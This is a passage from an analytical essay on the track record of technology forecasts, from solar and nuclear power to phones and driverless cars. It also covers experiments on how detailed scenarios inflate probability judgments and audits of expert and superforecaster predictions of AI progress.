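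The EIA figures and the first IEA figure come from Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*, an essay that traces the EIA's outlooks back to 1979. The early outlooks were fairly accurate, but later ones were far too pessimistic. In 2010, the agency expected solar power to supply just 0.03% of American electricity by 2035. The EIA attributes its recent errors to assuming that tax credits would expire on schedule and failing to foresee how fast solar cells would get cheaper. Assuming no change in policy can be a sensible way to show lawmakers what current law will do, but the resulting numbers were badly wrong as forecasts.

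The IEA's *Solar photovoltaic roadmap* (2010) was a vision of what governments could achieve with the right policies, yet its date for reaching 3,000 gigawatts of capacity, 2050, was still 24 years too late. The IEA knew that capacity had grown by over 40% a year since 2000, but the roadmap implied average growth of only about 11% a year after 2010. Growth averaged about 33% a year until early 2026, when capacity passed 3,000 gigawatts, according to the trade association SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026). The roadmap also expected system costs to fall by "more than 50%" in the first decade. They fell by 80%, which meets that forecast if it is graded literally.

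Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer examined the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and write in pv magazine that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar power were far too low. They favour an energy system that runs entirely on renewables, and they project much more solar than the IEA, with annual installations worldwide reaching 1,000 gigawatts at some point between 2025 and 2030. SolarPower Europe expects annual installations to fall by 8% in 2026, the first decline in over 20 years, and to reach about 864 gigawatts in 2030. The three researchers may therefore turn out to have projected too much solar, even though they are correcting forecasts that were too low.

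### Nuclear power

Forecasters made the opposite error about nuclear power. According to Farmer and Lafond, American forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which plants begun after 1970 cost, on average, 241% more than planned, or 3.4 times the estimate.

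Data from 107 American nuclear plants give a learning rate of −115%, meaning that the cost of a plant more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. An international guideline for estimating the cost of new reactors assumes a 6% fall per doubling. After three doublings, a plant would cost 83% of the original under the guideline's assumption and about ten times the original at the historical rate.

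Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard designs that American companies built most. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. This is evidence against one possible defence of the guideline, that engineers kept changing designs, so nobody built the same plant often enough to learn. They traced 72% of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than to the reactor and other physical parts.

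Safety rules changed while the number of nuclear plants grew, so the −115% figure doesn't show that building plants makes them more expensive. In Japan, costs were stable from 1980 to 2011. The same caution applies to falling costs, since production usually increases over time.

Forecasters could have considered in advance that factories make huge numbers of identical solar panels, while builders assemble each nuclear plant on its own site under local conditions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that uses this difference. Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much each project has to customise them, rather than what the technology will cost. They then looked up how fast the costs of similar technologies had fallen. When they checked the method against past costs of onshore wind, solar panels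 and solar thermal plants, 83 to 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with what happened. All three got cheaper, so the check doesn't show whether the method would have predicted nuclear power's failure to do so.

It is also unclear how common falling prices are. Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago. Yet 53 of the 66 technologies Farmer and Lafond studied had clearly become cheaper. Their sample probably overrepresents falling prices, because they used whatever price records they could find, and people tend to collect prices for things that are changing quickly. Someone who underestimates how far solar panel prices will fall may be assuming that prices stay roughly constant, as they do for most other technologies.

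The third pattern therefore holds for solar power, wind and batteries in the 2010s, but not for technology in general. Kahn and Wiener's predictions of cheap inventions show a similar divide between electronics and other fields, which fits Albright's explanation of computing's high score.

### How long technologies take to spread

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured the adoption of 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay varied greatly between countries and technologies, and was shorter for newer inventions.

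Those 45 years cover only the time before a technology arrives in a country. Common use takes longer. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. A forecast can therefore correctly predict where people will use a technology but misjudge how much they will use it.

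The 45-year average is a useful warning to anyone who expects a new machine to be widespread within a decade. But it comes from 15 technologies that all eventually became important, so it excludes products that failed to spread, such as the Picturephone. Mullins's average timing error had the same limitation.

Mobile phones spread much faster than that average, and faster than forecasters expected. The Economist reported in 1999 that AT&T had asked the consulting firm McKinsey in the early 1980s how many would be in use worldwide by the turn of the century. McKinsey noted that the handsets were heavy, the batteries ran out quickly and calls were expensive, and estimated 900,000. The world had more than 700 million mobile subscriptions in 2000. In other versions of the story, the estimate covered only the United States, which had about 109 million. Either way, the forecast was too low by a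 factor of at least 100. McKinsey described the phones of the time accurately but wrongly assumed that they would stay that way.

In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have 3,600 to 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. Nuclear plants became more expensive, and capacity in 2000 was only about 350 gigawatts. Adoption of solar power and mobile phones beat the forecasts after prices fell further than expected. In all three cases the errors about price and adoption occurred together, so counting them as independent evidence for two patterns would overstate the evidence.

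Driverless cars arrived later than their developers expected. In 2012, Google cofounder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020. If that service counts as fulfilling Brin's forecast, it came three years late, which is a modest error for a difficult technology.

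Forecasts of how many people would use driverless cars were much worse. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither happened. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week. That is about 3% of the roughly 16 million a week that Lyft gave in 2024, nearly all with human drivers.

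Driverless taxis now provide half a million rides a week, so anyone who said in 2020 that they would never work was wrong. But the prediction that most Lyft rides would be driverless is still unfulfilled five years after its deadline. That miss, like the Picturephone, is evidence against the second pattern, in which forecasters expect too little adoption. Zimmer and Musk had products to sell, whereas McKinsey was advising a company on whether to invest. People in those positions may err in different directions even when they look at similar evidence.

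### Uses that nobody planned

Histories of the telephone often describe social calls as a use the industry didn't intend. In *"Touch Someone"* (1988), the sociologist Claude Fischer found that American telephone companies spent decades selling the telephone for business, emergencies and household errands. Many managers regarded chatting as a misuse of the lines, and the industry didn't seriously advertise social calls until the 1920s.

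Fischer also describes a 1909 count of actual use, in which a telephone manager in Seattle listened to a sample of calls on a residential exchange. About 20% were orders to shops and other businesses, another 20% were from people's homes to their own businesses, 15% were social invitations and 30% were what the manager called idle gossip. Social calls made up nearly half of the sample, although the errands that companies advertised were common too. Alexander Graham Bell had predicted the network more accurately than the companies predicted its use. He told investors in 1878 that wires would one day connect private houses as well as shops and factories, so that people could talk across the country.

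Text messaging is a less clear case than people usually suggest, because the industry mostly misjudged how much people would use it, not what they would use it for. Engineers working on the European mobile phone standard designed it in the mid-1980s. Their design let phones send messages as well as receive them, so they had planned for personal messages, although early operators used it largely to tell customers that they had voicemail. By 2010 people were sending about six trillion messages a year, according to the International Telecommunication Union. Hardly anyone in the industry had expected that volume.

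Some forecasts of how people would use home computers were more accurate than others. In 1969 the department store Neiman Marcus offered a kitchen computer, made by Honeywell, that would store recipes and sold for about $10,000. Manufacturers in the early 1980s advertised computers for household accounts and education, but many buyers mainly played games. *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), by J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had both directed computer research for the US Defense Department, predicted that people would use networked computers to form communities based on shared interests instead of location. Many people now use computers in much this way for hours a day.

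Writers retell these three stories because the outcomes are surprising. They rarely tell the story of the washing machine, which people bought for its intended use, washing clothes. Even a large collection of unplanned uses can't show that such uses are typical, because it leaves out the uses that went to plan.

A fairer test would start from a list compiled for another purpose, such as Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies, which they chose because price data were available. The list includes electric cookers and beer, whose main uses have held no surprises. It also includes polyethylene, a plastic that its British makers first used mainly to insulate cables, including those in wartime radar sets. Its main use is now packaging. A researcher could count how many of the 66 have a main use today that differs from the planned one. Polyethylene would probably count, although it seldom appears among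 the famous examples of unplanned uses. Relying on famous examples may therefore leave out some dull surprises as well as exaggerate the interesting ones.

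## Experiments on how detailed stories change probability judgments

Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely to come true, because one more thing has to happen, but it also makes the story more convincing. Since the 1970s psychologists have tested how these two effects combine. Their results suggest that a scenario can mislead both its readers and its writer, even when every step is well researched.

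### Judging a story likelier than its ending

Two events together can never be more probable than one of them alone. Probability theorists call this the conjunction rule:

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*B*).

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, an error they named the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment, they questioned 115 professional forecasters at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most worked as analysts in companies, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The rest estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year.

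The forecasters' average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. The gap was smaller for another pair of questions, where the average was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to occur. The first probability is higher, and it raises people's estimates of the second. A reader of Ackerman and colleagues' videophone scenarios could easily make this mistake. If videophones had a 25% chance of wide use, and wide use had an 80% chance of saving energy, the chance of both was only 20%.

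None of the forecasters in Istanbul contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. Poland's government had imposed martial law seven months earlier, and the mention of an invasion may have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first group overlooked. In that case, the first group's 0.14% was the worse estimate. At least one of the two averages must be wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which.

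In other experiments, individuals contradicted themselves. In the best known, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Physicians made the same kind of error about symptoms, ranking an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone in 91% of cases. Training in statistics helped more than medical expertise did. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error about Linda when they rated each statement on a scale.

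Some psychologists object that people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", in which case preferring the richer description isn't a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman therefore ran a test that avoided the word. Students bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and could win $25 if their chosen sequence turned up during 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another added a green at the start, so it couldn't turn up unless the shorter one did too. Among those playing for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

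Rewording a question can greatly reduce the error. When students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When students instead estimated how many out of 100 men were in each group, 25% made this error. The share fell to 11% when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55 before estimating the combination. A scenario writer can do the same by putting a number on each step before judging the whole. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke the fallacy, so their percentages don't show how often it occurs in ordinary forecasting.

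### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Picturing an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without a chain of events leading to it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did.

Explaining an outcome has a similar effect. In a study published in 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues gave students real clinical case histories and asked them to explain some later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide or a run for political office. The students knew the event was hypothetical but still judged it more likely after explaining it. Scenario writers often explain hypothetical events in this way.

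Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues described an invented disease to students. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about it. Those who had to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it than the students who had only read about it. If this holds for technology, forecasters may give too much weight to a Moon base, which is easy to picture, and too little to a component that gets 10% cheaper every year. That would help explain the first and third suspected patterns, but it's only a guess, because the students were judging their own health, not the future of technology.

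Imagining a technology can also affect whether people adopt it. In 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter told some residents of Tempe, Arizona, about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits. About 20% of the first group and 47% of the second later subscribed. A widely read story about a technology could therefore make the adoption it describes slightly more likely, at least when its readers are the potential buyers.

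A common remedy is to ask people to explain a different outcome as well. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that this reduced the bias towards the outcome people had explained first. Consultants who run scenario exercises apply the same idea by asking clients to develop several futures instead of one.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Tetlock tested this remedy on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts imagined various ways that Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%.

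The experts had divided one vague possibility, that Canada would break up, into specific stories. Quebec might secede, and then Alberta might move closer to the United States while the Atlantic provinces stayed with Ontario. Each story seemed plausible while the expert was thinking about it, and the expert didn't lower the other probabilities to compensate. LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* adds that more detailed scenarios made the problem worse.

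Tetlock sorted experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but in these exercises they inflated their probabilities more than hedgehogs did, and foxes who specialised in the subject did so most. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss stories that didn't fit their theory. A well-informed, open-minded person can think of more routes to each outcome and takes more of them seriously. The people who seem best qualified to write scenarios may therefore also be the most likely to overestimate how likely those scenarios are.

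An expert whose probabilities add up to 158% can divide each one by 1.58, which turns 30% into 19%. But this assumes the exercise inflated every probability by the same proportion. According to LeCompte, imagining a change raised its probability more than imagining the status quo did, so the probabilities of change need to be reduced more. This difference is the most direct experimental support for the idea that scenarios push people towards expecting dramatic developments, although Tetlock's experts were forecasting politics, not technology.

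The exercises' effect on accuracy is less clear. Caplan reports that they raised the probabilities of events that didn't happen, and LeCompte calls the evidence of lower accuracy limited. Canada did stay together, but in 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by a margin of only about one percentage point. An expert could reasonably have given secession a substantial chance, but the total of 158% was an error regardless of the result.

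### Ten steps at 90% each

Critics of detailed scenarios often multiply the probabilities of the steps. If a story has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance, the chance that all of them happen is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

A reader who finds every step very likely may be surprised that the whole story will probably fail. The calculation is right for independent steps, but the steps of a good story usually depend on one another. The general rule is

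P(*A*₁ and *A*₂ and *A*₃ …) = P(*A*₁) × P(*A*₂ given *A*₁) × P(*A*₃ given *A*₁ and *A*₂) × …

so the probability of each later step has to assume that the earlier ones have already happened.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that batteries keep getting cheaper, and all ten steps depend on it. If batteries do get cheaper, each step has a 99% chance, and if they don't, each has a 9% chance. Each step still has an overall chance of 90%, because 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.9. But the whole story now has a chance of about 0.9 × 0.99^10, or 81%, instead of the 35% it would have if the steps were independent. Steps can also make each other less likely, for instance by competing for the same money, and then the chance of the whole story can fall below 35%. Depending on how the steps are related, it can be anywhere from zero to 90%, even though each step has a 90% chance.

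Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can go wrong, as in a well-known forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver divided Donald Trump's route to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. A single result can't prove that 2% was too low, but a candidate who survives the first stage has shown strengths that will help in the next. If Trump's chance had been 50% at the first stage and 80% at each later one, his overall chance would have been about 16%.

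Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of one particular story, but readers often care more about the outcome. Suppose the ten-step story has a 35% chance of happening and, if it doesn't, there is a 40% chance of reaching the same outcome another way. The outcome then has a 61% chance overall. A critic who shows that one step is impossible has ruled out the story, but the outcome may still be fairly likely.

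Scenarios can make some risks look too small. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probabilities by telling stories will think an outcome reached through a series of likely steps is more likely than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. If a plan depends on ten independent steps and each has a 10% chance of failing, the plan fails about 65% of the time. Someone who wrote a scenario about each possible failure and rejected them all as improbable would be far too confident in the plan.

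### Why write scenarios at all?

Tversky and Kahneman object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities, though they accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They also point out that a forecast has to risk being wrong to be useful. A prediction of 6 to 9% inflation is less likely to come true than one of 3 to 12%, but it may be more useful. A scenario with names, numbers and dates, such as AI 2027, makes many claims that could prove wrong, and readers can check each one.

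Writing a concrete story can also force an author to notice assumptions. An author who has to say who builds a machine, who pays for it and what it replaces may find that they have no answer to one of these questions. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found some support for this in 1989. People who treated a future event as having already happened gave more reasons for it, and more specific ones, than people who treated it as merely possible. This is evidence that imagining an event as certain helps people produce explanations, but not that the explanations are right.

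Scenarios may also prepare organisations for decisions. The usual example is Shell, whose planners described a sharp rise in oil prices before it happened in 1973. But nobody knows how Shell would have done without scenarios, and companies rarely publicise exercises that taught them nothing. Paul Schoemaker, one of the most cited writers on scenario planning, called the evidence for its usefulness "anecdotal" in 2004. There is also anecdotal evidence against it. Molitor (2009), in *Scenarios*, looked back on some 50 years in forecasting and could not recall a scenario exercise that had been worth the effort.

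The experimental evidence on judgment is mixed. Schoemaker found in 1993 that management students who had built scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which was probably an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow. Tetlock's experts also took more possibilities seriously, but their probabilities then added up to far more than 100%. LeCompte reports one clear benefit from Tetlock's exercises, which is that experts who went back over past conditions remembered their own old forecasts somewhat more accurately. Mullins's audit can't settle the matter, because its scenario-based forecasts often covered different subjects from the trend forecasts that did better.

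In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose combining scenarios with probabilities because the two serve different purposes. Planners would use scenarios to describe plausible futures, then ask forecasters how likely each one is. If the forecasters did not write the scenarios, their estimates may also be less affected by imagining and explaining them. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, however, finds serious weaknesses in expert judgment, statistical models, prediction markets and scenario planning when they are used to forecast rare, high-impact events.

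### Experts who write for months

Participants in most of these experiments read a few sentences or imagined an event for a few minutes. Someone writing a long scenario may work on it for months, look up how often similar events have happened, calculate the combined probability of the steps and send drafts to critics. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training in such habits improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11% in tournaments on world politics. Careful authors can probably avoid the most obvious conjunction errors.

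But months of work could also strengthen the bias, because the author spends them imagining and explaining one future. Experience may not correct the bias. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude that experts often give poor probabilities in fields where they have little background data and rarely learn how their judgments turned out. Someone who forecasts technology twenty years ahead may retire before learning whether even the first forecasts were right.

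A direct test would have scenario writers estimate the probability of the main outcome before they start writing and again when they finish. A second group would make both estimates from the same evidence without writing a story. If the writers' estimates rose much more than the second group's, the writing would be the likely cause. Later events could show whether the rise had made the forecasts better or worse.

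## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI progress

The most famous early forecasts of AI fit the first suspected pattern, in which forecasters overestimate dramatic capabilities. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which gives a signed timing error of +30 years. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to design better machines would arrive around 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

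In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many such predictions and concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon's most quoted line, from 1960, is that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. A 1970 article in Life magazine attributed an even bolder prediction to Minsky, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article has other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

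Optimism was also less widespread than the quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The median therefore fell between 1992 and 2022, which was too early, but nearly three quarters of the group expected it to take more than 20 years, longer than the forecasts that appeared in magazines.

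In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which implied a date for human-level AI. Dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common, and experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. They also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it. But people who publish a date are not a random sample. Muehlhauser examined a collection of individual forecasts and found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The preference for dates 15 to 25 years ahead may partly reflect the habits of these groups.

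### The AI Impacts surveys

Surveys avoid some of this problem by asking the same questions of everyone who meets a stated condition. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. In the first, 352 researchers replied, about 21% of those invited. All had recently published at one of two leading machine learning conferences.

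Grace asked researchers for the year by which AI had an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. The blogger Scott Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023 and at first found them "just right". The researchers had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023 and to play poker at championship level in 2019, and both dates were correct. Alexander counted six milestones that they had dated too early and six that they had dated too late.

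AI had reached eleven of the milestones in his table, on average about two years before the median forecast. The ones it reached early all involved language, speech, images or code. Five others were overdue, including telephone banking, the video games StarCraft and Angry Birds, and laundry. As with Mullins's data, averaging only the milestones reached leaves out the overdue ones and makes the forecasters look too cautious.

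Alexander changed his mind after looking at the second survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016. About 740 researchers replied, only 45 of whom had taken part before. This time, all nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023 came earlier than the median forecast, and eight came before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance.

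Some of the nine milestones had already been reached when Grace surveyed researchers in 2022. A program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. They may have assumed that a question about something AI could already do must mean something harder. That wouldn't explain their errors on the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey. The researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years. A stricter judge might have dated some of them later, since the first ChatGPT often got facts wrong, but would have had to add several years to each to make the forecasts accurate.

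Alexander's explanation is that many researchers were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of predicting a date. He cites Platt's law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always place it about 30 years away. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast dates moved later by a median of three years, halfway between the six years expected if everyone had repeated the same number of years and the zero expected if everyone had kept the same date. Someone who always answers "in about six years" will be right if asked six years beforehand, and this may account for some of the 2016 survey's success. The order in which researchers in 2022 expected AI to reach the milestones also barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

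Forecasts also depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2016 Grace asked some researchers when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their median answer was 2061. Others first considered particular occupations and then said when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Their median answer was 77 years later, in 2138, though the two questions describe nearly the same thing.

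The third survey, described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), had 2,778 participants. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a year. AI Impacts reports that participants still gave very different answers to the two wordings.

These headline dates also depend on the analysts' judgement. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst then chooses how to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and how to combine the curves into one.

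### Thirty years from a famous proof

The surveys included a question about when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2023 the researchers expected this to take another 27 years, until about 2050. In December 2024 Grace put the same question to more than 1,000 researchers in a fourth survey, and their median answer was about 2054. AI had become much better at mathematics in between, but the predicted date was still nearly 30 years away, as Platt's law would suggest.

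In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. If that counts as the event, it came 28 years earlier than predicted by a forecast less than two years old. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, about 40 years too late. The median forecast for this milestone moved up to 2037 in the 2022 survey, then slipped to 2045 in 2023.

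Other groups expected the breakthrough sooner, though few expected it this soon. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question from October 2024 on the forecasting website Metaculus, drew only 17 forecasters. Their median was December 2035, with about a quarter of the probability before 2030, even though the question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

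The forecasters underestimated how good AI would become at mathematics in general. The Navier–Stokes proof alone would be weak evidence of this, because they had given it a 10% chance, but hundreds of other solutions followed within weeks, which would not have happened if the proof had been a lucky exception.

### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters are people selected for their unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought superforecasters and subject experts together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

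The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. The first three are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
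| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little AI progress, and the superforecasters expected less than the experts every time. Yet across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters still had their general forecasting skill, but it did not help them predict AI progress.

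The participants expected too much of two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. These errors are evidence against the suspicion that forecasters underestimate how cheap technologies will become and how widely they will be adopted.

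Unlike most audits of old forecasts, this one included baselines. The typical individual did not beat either of two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely disasters that didn't occur. On the AI benchmarks, assuming no change would have been very inaccurate.

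Alexander describes a similar result from Metaculus. Its forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, but the gain on 56 AI questions was only about 70% of the gain on all 1,373 questions. Metaculus may have asked harder questions about AI, so this doesn't prove that AI is harder to forecast.

### Enthusiasts forecast 2025

Respondents to the AI Digest survey at the end of 2024 expected much faster progress. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed their forecasts for the end of 2025.

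| | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
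| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for research tasks and mathematics were almost exactly right. But OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Some participants therefore started much closer to the final result than the table suggests.

Forecasters erred in the other direction on SWE-bench Verified, overestimating progress. The best score after o3 was already 71.7%, so the median forecast of 88% implied a gain of 16 points, but the actual gain was 9. Some participants argued that companies would train their models specifically for this test. Epoch AI found that 87% of the benchmark's problems could be solved by at least one model, so faulty problems probably don't explain why no single model got close to 88%. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher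 who came third in the survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

Forecasts of revenue had the largest error. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8 times. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated number explains a small part of the error. Even people who were unusually confident about AI underestimated how much customers would pay for it. This supports the second suspected pattern, although revenue measures spending, not the number of users.

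The same forecasters expected public concern to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about 50%. OpenAI also raised its rating of how much its models could help someone create chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The rating went from "medium" to "high", a change the forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the others. One reason may be that people who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive can still agree about benchmarks. For example, someone may expect scores to rise quickly but think high scores mean little for ordinary work. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a follow-up survey that again asks about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion.

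### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger exercise in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). About once a month, the institute collects forecasts from several hundred AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the same people answer repeatedly, so researchers can track how their forecasts change.

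In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

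This error looks worse than it was because, as a reader of the institute's article pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. A score of 33% means five correct answers, and 14% means about two. The best four models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, making three different problems between them, and two more brought the total to five. Still, the best score soon reached 53%, or eight problems, so the panel had clearly expected too little.

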